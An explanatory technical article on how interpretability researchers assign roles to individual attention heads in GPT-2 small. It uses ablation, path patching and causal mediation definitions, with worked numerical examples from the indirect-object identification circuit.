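# Ablation and path patching for assigning roles to individual attention heads

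## Attention heads, the residual stream and what it means to give a head a role

Attention heads are units that run in parallel inside each layer of a transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current language models. Each head copies information from earlier words in a text to the word the model is processing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, often give individual heads names that describe a job, such as "moves names" or "suppresses duplicates". These names rest largely on two kinds of experiment. In ablation, a researcher replaces a head's output while the model runs, so that it no longer carries its normal information, and measures how the model's answer changes. In path patching, the researcher replaces the head's output with its value on a different text, but lets the change reach only a chosen later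 part of the model.

In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small fills in a missing name. OpenAI released this language model in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, very few by present standards, and 12 layers of 12 heads each. A label such as 9.9 means layer 9, head 9, counting both from zero.

### The residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector. In GPT-2 small this is a list of 768 numbers that encodes which token it is and where in the text it stands. Every later component leaves that vector in place and adds another one to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the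 layers communicate through it. Apart from some constant terms, the stream at one token position after the last layer is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{144 heads}} h + \sum_{\text{12 MLPs}} m$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector, each $h$ is the output of one head at that position, and each $m$ is the output of an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions.

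Because the stream is a sum, whatever a head in layer 3 adds is still there in layer 11, unless something in between adds its negative. A component in layer 11 can read it directly, without relying on layers 4 to 10. In principle, a researcher can also remove one head's term and leave the other 156 unchanged. In a real run, though, the later heads and MLPs compute their terms from the stream, so changing one term changes theirs too, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

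### What a head reads and what it writes

A head has four matrices: query, key, value and output. At the last token of a sentence, for example, a head multiplies the stream at that token by the query matrix to get a short vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small) called the query. It multiplies the stream at the same token and at every earlier one by the key matrix to get a key for each. The dot product of the query with a token's key, divided by the square root of 64, is that token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called attention weights. The grid of weights for all pairs of tokens is the head's attention pattern, and when a token gets a large weight, researchers say that the head "attends" to it.

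The other two matrices settle what moves. The value matrix turns the stream at each token into a value vector, the head averages these vectors using the attention weights, and the output matrix maps the average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $i$ is the position where the head writes, $j$ runs over the positions it reads from, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The queries and keys affect only $A$. The product $W_O W_V$ is the same for every token and every text. So a head that attends to "Mary" might add a vector that makes "Mary" more likely as the next word, makes it less likely, or has nothing to do with names. The attention pattern would be the same in all three cases.

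Most transformer code stacks the averages from a layer's heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, which hides how separate the heads are. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head and adding the heads' separate outputs gives exactly the same result. A later head computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that contains the earlier head's output, so the earlier head can affect it through any of the three. They call these effects Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it passes on.

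### From the stream to a prediction

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Each token has its own row in the matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the stream. A head can therefore directly raise a token's logit by adding a vector that points along the token's row, or lower it by adding one that points the opposite way.

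One further step, LayerNorm, complicates this. The model applies it to the stream before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 numbers in $x$ (with a tiny constant inside $\sigma$ for stability), and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. A researcher can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The division by $\sigma$ has to stay because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream at that position. If a head's output makes $\sigma$ larger, everything else in the stream is scaled down slightly before it reaches the next component.

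In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note that LayerNorm's division by $\sigma$ connects each component to almost every later one, and they measured the error from ignoring this connection. For each head in GPT-2 small, they computed the contribution to the correct next token's logit with $\sigma$ held at its recorded value. Then they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed LayerNorm and measured the change in the logit. The difference between the two figures averaged 49% of the size of that change. It was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to run without the division. Any calculation that freezes $\sigma$ is therefore an approximation, and not always a close one. They worked with single logits on ordinary text, so the error in a comparison between two names could be smaller or larger.

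### The indirect-object task

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues use these labels for the positions that matter:

- IO, the indirect object: "Mary"
- S1, the first mention of the subject: the first "John"
- S2, the second mention of the subject: the second "John"
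- END, the last token, "to", where the model predicts the next word

The sentences come from 15 templates and 100 first names. The two names in the opening clause can appear in either order, so always picking the first name would not work. One rule that works is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

Their main score is the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the subject's name at END. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the IO name over the subject's name. It gives the IO name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. The average probability of the IO name is still only 49%, and most of the rest goes to words that are neither name.

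Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this score more than the alternatives. A component that raises both names equally cancels in the subtraction, so the score is unaffected by whatever makes the model expect a name in the first place. The score is also nearly linear in the stream. Leaving LayerNorm aside, it is the dot product of the stream with one fixed direction (the row for "Mary" minus the row for "John"), so the contributions of different components add up. Probabilities are less convenient because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is coarser still. When 99.3% of answers are right, removing a head could greatly reduce the margin between the names without changing many answers.

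The logit difference rises when the right name's logit rises or the wrong name's logit falls. If the wrong name starts out ahead, an intervention that merely damages the model can look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda advise also looking at the two logits separately.

### Importance, specificity and role

Studies of this kind usually try to find a circuit. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subset of that graph that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads, including "name movers", which copy the answer, and "S-inhibition heads", which steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

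If removing a head lowers the logit difference, that is evidence that the head matters for IOI, but not that it matters specifically for IOI, since the same removal might harm the model on any English text. Giving the head a role also requires saying what it computes and which later component uses the result. For example, a head might attend to S2 and add a signal to the name movers' queries that makes them attend less to "John".

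*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ranks claims about attention heads from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (the information can be extracted from the activations), effect under intervention, specific contribution, and mechanistic role. Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small supports a claim about halfway up this ranking. The model had to continue a repeated list of four words, so after seeing the whole list and then its first three words again, it should predict the fourth. Huang set each of the 144 heads to zero in turn, picked the five whose removal reduced performance most on half of the examples, and tested those five on the other half. Removing one of them reduced performance by 0.412 nats (units of natural log-probability) on average, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random, and none of 1,000 random sets of five reduced it as much.

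So these heads matter, but it is much less clear whether they matter for copying in particular. Removing them also hurt performance on an arithmetic task, and the extra harm to copying was not reliably larger than it was for random heads (p = 0.078, and p = 0.274 in a larger rerun), though the same contrast was clear in the smaller model DistilGPT2. Arithmetic is arguably a poor control, since GPT-2 small gets none of the sums right even before any heads are removed. Still, four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where a head could well be doing something that all later processing needs, and Huang makes no claim about what any of them computes.

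Whole circuits show a similar gap. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks, including IOI, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, removing the circuit hurt performance more than removing a random set of components of the same size and kind. But removing another task's circuit hurt nearly as much. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more under one method of selecting circuits, and by 5.4 more under another. This bears only partly on heads, because MLPs account for much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs.

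A head with low specificity can still have a role, even though the ladder places role above specificity. A head that copies whatever word it attends to would have a definite role and could serve dozens of tasks. Two of the three heads common to all the Llama circuits attended to task-relevant tokens in every task, which is consistent with this. Low specificity counts against calling a head "the IOI head", but it doesn't show what the head does.

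### Why the attention pattern is not enough

The easiest evidence to obtain about a head's role is its attention pattern, and researchers used to read it fairly directly as an explanation of what a model was doing. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how this practice lost support. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of which tokens mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter then distinguished whether an explanation looks sensible to people from whether it matches what the model computes, two questions that the dispute had conflated. For example, a head that attends from "her" to "lawyer" looks as if it works out whom the pronoun refers to, but the model may not use it for that.

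A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little to a head's output, because the weight multiplies a vector that may be short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, an early transformer from Google, and found that the special token separating two passages received large weights but contributed little. For that token, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors.

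The vector's direction also matters. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) multiply the attention weight by the vector's relative length and by the cosine of the angle between the vector and the layer's output. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this product was better than the attention weight alone at predicting which tokens the model could do without. In heads they examined in Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received a great deal of attention but added very little to the output.

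Better measures of this kind describe what a head moves and from where, but they don't identify the later component that uses it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token after it and copies that token forward. It can do this only because a head in an earlier layer has written, at each position, which token came just before. The earlier head's attention pattern shows only that it attends to the previous token, and wouldn't reveal that the head supplies the keys for induction.

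Wang and colleagues found similar complications in the IOI circuit. Two heads attend to names much as the name movers do but lower the logit of the attended name. Some induction heads have the usual attention pattern, but their output mainly marks the position of S1 in this task. An influential head can also have an attention pattern that doesn't stand out. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), head 7 of layer 30 looked unremarkable on all six attention metrics, and only ablation revealed its influence.

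Researchers intervene on heads because attention patterns alone can't establish that a head's output affects the model's answer. If they change the output while keeping the input the same, and the answer changes, then the output made a difference. Replacing the whole output tests whether the head matters, and repeating this on other tasks tests whether it matters for one task in particular. To get evidence for a role, researchers also have to change only what the head sends to the component that supposedly uses its output, and check separately what the head writes.

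## Causal definitions: total, direct and indirect effects of a head

A researcher who changes a head's output can let the later heads and MLPs respond to the change or hold them at their original values. The two choices can give very different numbers for the same head, and papers don't always use the same names for them. The terms "total", "direct" and "indirect effect" come from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

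### Pearl's definitions

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Let $x$ stand for taking the drug and $x^*$ for not taking it, $Z$ for the amount of aspirin and $Y$ for recovery. Then $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}$ is the recovery of a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Pearl defines three averages over patients:

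$$\text{total} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$
$$\text{natural direct} = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$
$$\text{natural indirect} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. "Natural" means that the amount of aspirin is what that patient would have chosen, not an amount fixed by the experimenter.

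In a linear model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in general they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the patient takes none when untreated. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment cures the patient.

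Some statisticians define the indirect effect with the drug already given, as $E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}]$. *Equivalence between direct and indirect effects with different sets of intermediate variables* (2016) adopts this definition, under which the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. For the patient above, withholding the aspirin removes the whole benefit, so the indirect effect now equals the total effect. The two definitions differ only in whether the indirect effect includes the interaction between the drug and the aspirin.

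Pearl also defines a path-specific effect for any chosen set of paths in a causal graph. The researcher picks which arrows may carry the change, then gives each variable new values along those arrows and old values along all the others. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome. Path patching applies this idea to a transformer.

### The head as mediator and the head as cause

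Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They point out that a researcher can run the same sentence through a network under any intervention. This avoids the main difficulty of medical studies, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

One study of gender bias in GPT-2 includes the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer, and the score is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring". The cause is the change from "she" to "he" in the input, and the mediator is an attention head. To get a head's indirect effect, the study ran the "she" sentence but gave only that head the attention weights it has in the "he" sentence. To get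 the direct effect, it ran the "he" sentence but kept that head's weights from the "she" sentence.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use the same three terms, but for them the cause is a change to the component itself. They studied whole attention layers, and the definitions apply equally well to a single head. Let $h$ be the head's normal output and $\tilde h$ its replacement. Let $m$ be the normal outputs of all later components, and $\tilde m$ the outputs they produce when they respond to the replacement. If $Y$ is the logit difference, then

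$$\text{total} = Y(h, m) - Y(\tilde h, \tilde m)$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(h, m) - Y(\tilde h, m)$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(h, m) - Y(h, \tilde m)$$

With the subtraction in this order, a head that helps the model has a positive effect; McGrath and colleagues subtract the other way round. (Their formula for the indirect effect takes $\tilde m$ from a run on the other prompt. That would include changes that have nothing to do with the head, so the version above follows their verbal description, an effect "via downstream units".)

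Measuring the total effect takes only one run with the head replaced. To measure the direct effect, the researcher replaces the head but holds every later component at its value from the normal run. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher records the later components during the total-effect run and inserts those values into a run where the head is normal.

"Indirect effect of a head" has two meanings. Vig and colleagues use it for the part of the *input's* effect that the head carries, while McGrath and colleagues use it for the part of the *head's* effect that later components carry. What Vig and colleagues call a head's indirect effect is close to what McGrath and colleagues call its total effect. In both cases the researcher runs the original sentence, gives the head its activity from another sentence, and lets all later components respond. However, Vig and colleagues replace only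 the attention weights and measure proportional changes, so the numbers aren't interchangeable. Vig and colleagues' direct effect has no counterpart in McGrath and colleagues' scheme, because it measures how the new sentence acts through everything except the head.

Treating the head as the cause is more useful for questions about roles, because it separates the head's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other components.

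### Direct logit attribution

A head's direct effect has a simple formula. Let $d$ be the unembedding row for "Mary" minus the row for "John", with everything in the final LayerNorm except the division by $\sigma$ already folded in. Since the final stream is a sum, the logit difference is also a sum, apart from a constant:

$$Y = \frac{d \cdot x_0}{\sigma} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \frac{d \cdot h}{\sigma} + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \frac{d \cdot m}{\sigma}$$

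Now replace one head's output and hold everything else fixed, including $\sigma$. All the other terms cancel when the two runs are subtracted, which leaves

$$\text{direct} = \frac{d \cdot (h - \tilde h)}{\sigma}$$

If the replacement is zero, this is $d \cdot h / \sigma$, the head's output projected on the answer's direction and rescaled, which researchers call direct logit attribution. For example, if $d \cdot h$ is 24 and $\sigma$ is 12, the head adds 2 to the logit difference. If the replacement comes from another prompt, the effect has a second term, $d \cdot \tilde h/\sigma$. McGrath and colleagues expect this term to be negligible when the other prompt is well chosen, because the head's output on that prompt should not favor the original answer.

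The method needs no intervention, since one ordinary run gives the contributions of all 144 heads, the 12 MLPs and the starting vector, which together account for the whole logit difference. But it measures only what a head writes at the last position, because the model computes its prediction from that position. A head that writes at the second "John" has a direct effect of exactly zero, even if it is important, because another head has to move its information to the end of the sentence.

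The formula also depends on freezing $\sigma$, which caused the large errors that Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Those errors vanished in their fine-tuned version without the division by $\sigma$. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain this, because a control model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place had an average error of 58%, up from 49%.

### Which later components count as part of the direct route

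"Direct" is also ambiguous. McGrath and colleagues hold all other units fixed, whereas Wang and colleagues hold only the other heads fixed and let the MLPs and LayerNorm respond. Under the second definition, an effect that goes from a head through an MLP to the logits is direct, and an effect is indirect only if it passes through another head.

| Quantity | Later heads | Later MLPs | Final $\sigma$ |
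|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Direct effect as Baroni and colleagues compute it | fixed | fixed | recomputed |
| Direct effect as Wang and colleagues compute it | fixed | recomputed | recomputed |
| Total effect | recomputed | recomputed | recomputed |

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference and the last MLP subtracts 0.4 in response. McGrath and colleagues would report a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.4, whereas Wang and colleagues would report a direct effect of 0.6 and no indirect effect. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs do often counteract what attention layers have written.

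The broader definition suits a search for chains of heads, like the one Wang and colleagues carried out. But a large direct effect in this sense is weaker evidence about what a head writes, because an MLP could turn the head's output into a higher logit for "Mary" even if the head wrote nothing along $d$. A researcher therefore also needs to look at a head's output before calling it a name mover. Wang and colleagues projected the outputs of their candidate heads onto the unembedding rows of the two names. They left out the LayerNorm scale and report that more elaborate approximations gave similar results.

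### Two invented heads

An invented model gives "Mary" a logit difference of 5.0 over "John". Three of its heads matter here, all acting at the last position, and $\sigma$ stays fixed.

The *writer* attends to "Mary" and adds a vector whose projection on $d$, after scaling, is 2.0. No later component reads it.

The *copier* raises each name's score in proportion to its attention to that name. Its contribution is 4 × (weight on "Mary" − combined weight on the two occurrences of "John"). In a normal run these weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so it contributes 2.4.

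The *steerer* is in an earlier layer and writes a vector at right angles to $d$, so its own projection is zero. This vector enters the copier's query and lowers the attention scores for "John" by about 1.39. Without this vector, the copier would give each name 0.5 of its attention and contribute nothing.

The other components supply the remaining 0.6. Setting each head to zero in turn gives these effects:

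| Head | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Steerer | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Copier | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

A researcher who looked only at direct effects would leave the steerer out of the circuit, because it has no direct effect. Total effects alone don't distinguish the steerer from the copier, so a researcher who relied on them might conclude that both heads move names. Total effects also can't be read as shares of the output, because the same 2.4 counts for both the copier and the steerer. The total effects of the three heads add up to 6.8, while the direct effects and the remaining 0.6 add up to 5.0.

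A head with a large total effect but almost no direct effect acts through a later component. Total and direct effects don't identify that component or show whether the head affects its query, key or value. They don't settle the writer's role either, since a direct effect of 2.0 could come from raising the logit for "Mary" or lowering the one for "John". In the IOI circuit, the nearest real counterparts of the writer and the copier are the name movers, and those of the steerer are the S-inhibition heads.

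### When the parts do not add up to the total

In that example, direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect for every head. This always holds under McGrath and colleagues' definitions when $\sigma$ is frozen, because the logit difference is then a sum of projections. The direct effect is the change in the head's own term, and the indirect effect is the combined change in all later terms. If $\sigma$ is recomputed, the two effects no longer add up exactly to the total.

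Wang and colleagues' definitions can break it completely, because the direct and indirect routes can meet in the same MLP. Suppose a head writes one unit of some signal and a later head copies it, adding a second unit. A late MLP reads the sum and contributes

$$Y = 3 \times \min(1, \text{signal})$$

to the logit difference. With two units of signal it contributes 3, and one unit would have been enough.

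- Total effect: replacing the first head removes its unit and also the copy, so the MLP's contribution falls from 3 to 0. The effect is 3.
- Direct effect: the copying head keeps its recorded output, so one unit remains and the MLP still contributes 3. The effect is 0.
- Indirect effect: the first head's unit still reaches the MLP but the copy is gone. Again one unit remains, and the effect is 0.

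So the total is 3 and both parts are 0. If the MLP contributed only when both units were present, each part would be 3 and they would add up to 6. As with Pearl's patient, two causes jointly produce an effect in the model, and different definitions either leave it out or count it twice.

The choice of score can also keep the direct and indirect effects from adding up to the total effect. Suppose the logit difference between two names is 6, and a head contributes 3 directly and 3 indirectly. If we consider only those two names, removing either contribution lowers the probability of the correct one from 99.8% to 95.3%, while removing both lowers it to 50%. The total effect is about 50 percentage points, but the direct and indirect effects add up to only about 9.

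### An early result: the parts nearly add up

Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects came close to adding up to the total effect, although they had reason to expect a mismatch of this kind because GPT-2 is far from linear. This held both for the most influential heads in GPT-2 small and when they intervened on all heads at once. Here the input is the cause and the heads are the mediators. The heads also seemed to act fairly independently, since the sum of their separate indirect effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every size of GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

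The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if a head's change has the same effect in the "she" sentence as in the "he" sentence, a condition called no interaction. Vig and colleagues tested this by plotting one effect against the other for every head and every example. The best-fit line had a slope of 1.04 and passed through the origin, as expected without interaction, but it explained only 78% of the variance, so the two effects could differ noticeably for individual heads in individual sentences.

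### Interaction inside patching estimates

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the near-additivity was partly a result of changing only one pronoun. Their analysis starts from the two ways of patching an activation between a normal prompt $a$ and a comparison prompt $a'$. In *noising*, the researcher runs the normal prompt and inserts the head's output $M(a')$ from the comparison prompt. In *denoising*, the researcher runs the comparison prompt and inserts the head's output $M(a)$ from the normal one:

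$$\text{noising effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$
$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The noising effect is the head's total effect under resample ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the natural indirect effect and call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. These terms are easy to confuse because Pearl's "natural indirect effect" matches their pure indirect effect if the comparison prompt is the reference.

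The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It measures how much more the head's output matters when the rest of the model is also processing the normal prompt. If everything after the head were linear, the interaction would be zero. Otherwise, every noising estimate includes it, and its size can't be determined from one such estimate.

They measured both effects for each head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each comparison prompt had the same template as its IOI prompt, but with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". These are some of their averages, in units of logit difference:

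| Head | Group in the IOI circuit | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token (detects a repeated name) | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover (lowers the name it attends to) | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

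Inserting the output of 9.9 into a run on unrelated names raises the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it from a normal run lowers the difference by only 0.29. The head writes "Mary" into the residual stream, which favors that name in any sentence, but in a normal run other heads make up for most of its loss. Removing the name mover 9.6 even raises the logit difference, so it would rank 142nd out of 144 heads on the noising figures alone.

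The S-inhibition head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern, and the invented steerer suggests why. Its output steers name movers away from the repeated name. The comparison sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so there is no useful name to steer towards, and inserting the output has no effect. The same applies to the heads that detect the repeated name. Nine heads in the circuit belong to this group, counting the induction heads and the previous-token heads that supply them. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, while denoising leaves out eight. So each ranking misses heads that the other finds.

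The size of the interaction depends on the prompts as well as the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the difference in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything else that reaches the stream at that layer, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the rest of the model (its matrix of second derivatives). If the prompts barely differ, both differences are small and so is the interaction. This is their explanation for what Vig and colleagues found.

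Their rank correlations between noising and denoising mostly fit this. The correlation was 0.996 for a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, and 0.919 for IOI when the comparison prompt swaps the two names. With three unrelated names it fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. But a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues gave only 0.603, lower than the near-additive results of Vig and colleagues might suggest. Effects can be similar in size and still rank the heads differently, particularly if many of them are close to zero.

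Heads also interact in ways that a list of single-head effects would not have predicted. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact. When the circuit's outputs have been replaced, those 118 heads push the model towards the wrong name, and replacing their outputs as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

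Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose using the interaction as a clue to a head's role. A negative value suggests that other heads can stand in for the head, and a positive value suggests that it depends on them. The groups in the IOI circuit mostly follow this pattern. But the figures are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads the denoising effect varies between prompts by more than its mean. The sign can also be a poor guide to a head's role. Three of the backup heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions, yet their effects hardly change when the name movers are removed. S-inhibition heads, which help the model, and negative name movers, which hurt it, both have positive interactions.

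Removing heads in pairs distinguishes some of these cases. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repeated name, removing either head has a smaller effect once the other is gone, as one would expect if they form a chain. The harm done by the negative name movers also depends on the S-inhibition heads. For example, removing head 8.6 reduces the harm done by head 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62.

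## Removing one head: zero, mean and resample ablation

The simplest experiment on a head is to replace its output, recompute every later component, and measure how much the answer changes. This change is the head's total effect. Its size depends on what the researcher replaces the output with, and on details that papers often leave unstated, such as where in the code the replacement happens and how the answer is scored.

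### Three replacement values

Let $h(x)$ be the head's output on a prompt $x$, and let $D$ be a reference set of prompts. McGrath and colleagues define the common replacements $\tilde h$ as follows:

$$\text{zero: } \tilde h = 0$$
$$\text{mean: } \tilde h = \bar h = E_{x' \sim D}[h(x')]$$
$$\text{resample: } \tilde h = h(x'), \quad x' \sim D$$

To see what each one removes, split the head's output into two parts:

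$$h(x) = \bar h + \big(h(x) - \bar h\big)$$

A head's output can be split into a constant part, which is the same for every prompt, and a varying part, which changes from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes only the varying part. Resample ablation keeps the constant part and replaces the varying part with the one from another prompt.

Suppose a head writes 5 units along one direction of the residual stream. Four of these units are the same on every prompt in the task and signal that a name comes next, and the remaining unit depends on which name. On the comparison prompt, which has a different name, the head writes 3 units.

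| Ablation | Value after replacement | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Mean | 4 | −1 |
| Resample | 3 | −2 |

Only one fifth of the shift under zero ablation is related to the name. If the model's answer gets much worse, it may be because later components no longer receive the signal that a name is due. Under resampling, half of the shift comes from losing the right name's signal and half from adding the wrong name's. More generally, if both prompts come independently from $D$, the average squared shift under resampling is exactly twice that under mean ablation.

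Averaging over many resampled prompts generally gives a different effect from mean ablation, unless the rest of the model is linear. As McGrath and colleagues note, mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many different activations. Suppose that a later MLP adds 2 to the logit difference only when the value along this direction is above 3.5. Half of the comparison prompts give 3 and the other half give 5, so the mean is 4. For the same head, mean ablation has no effect because the value stays above the threshold, resampling lowers the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts, or 1 on average, and zero ablation lowers it by 2 every time.

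McGrath and colleagues consider resample ablation probably the most principled choice, because it inserts only values that the model produces on some prompt, while a mean may be a value that never occurs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) groups mean and resample ablation together, since both stay closer to the model's usual activations than zero ablation does, and both remove task-specific information while preserving general processing such as grammar. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) offers another option, which is to insert the constant that least harms the model's performance.

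### Why zero is an awkward choice

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results on the IOI task. They suggest, without testing this, that the noise arises because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a fixed bias.

One such constant is built into GPT-2. The model adds a learned vector $b_V$ to each of a head's value vectors. Since the attention weights sum to one, this vector passes through the averaging unchanged:

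$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O (W_V x_j + b_V) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j + W_O b_V$$

The last term is the same at every position in every prompt. We could move it from the head to the constant that the attention layer adds without changing the model's output. But zero ablation of the head could then have a different effect, because it would no longer remove this term. Mean and resample ablation would have the same effect in both versions, because the term is in both the head's original output and the replacement, so it cancels in the difference between them.

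Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, and a head that marks the repetition writes much the same thing each time, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the signal the researchers wanted to remove.

They also computed a separate average for each sentence template. The third token is a name in "Then, Mary and John went to the store" but the word "and" in "After Mary and John went to the store". An average over both templates would mix what a head does at a name with what it does at a conjunction, and inserting it would disturb the grammar as well as the names. Within one template, each position has the same grammatical role. Every name, place and object had to be a single token so that the positions lined up.

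Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output at particular token positions. The other single-head studies in this section replaced it at every position, so their results can combine the effects of several things a head does in different parts of a text.

### An early study, and what its prunable heads show

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, carried out an early systematic study of this kind. They multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, normally 1, and set the mask to 0 for one head at a time. They did this in two models, a transformer that translates English into French and a BERT model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

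Most removals changed very little. The part of the translation model that reads the English sentence has 96 self-attention heads, and removing one had a statistically significant effect on BLEU in only 8 cases. BLEU scores the overlap between a translation and a reference translation from 0 to 100. Four of those 8 removals improved the score. The individual changes ranged from −0.53 to +0.24, against a baseline of 36.05. With 96 tests at the 1% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

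Michel and colleagues also removed all the heads in a layer except the best one, and for most layers this made little difference. But in the last layer that connects the French output to the English input, keeping only one head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) objected that they had picked the best head using the test set and had reduced only one layer at a time. They then picked the head on one dataset and tested it on another. The loss was not significant in any of BERT's 12 layers, but it was significant in half of the translation model's 18 layers.

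When Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model together, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably suffered. Beyond that, it fell sharply. So although almost any single head was dispensable, most of the heads could not be removed together. They got better results by choosing the order of removal according to how sensitive the model's loss was to small changes in each head's mask, rather than by the effect of removing each head alone.

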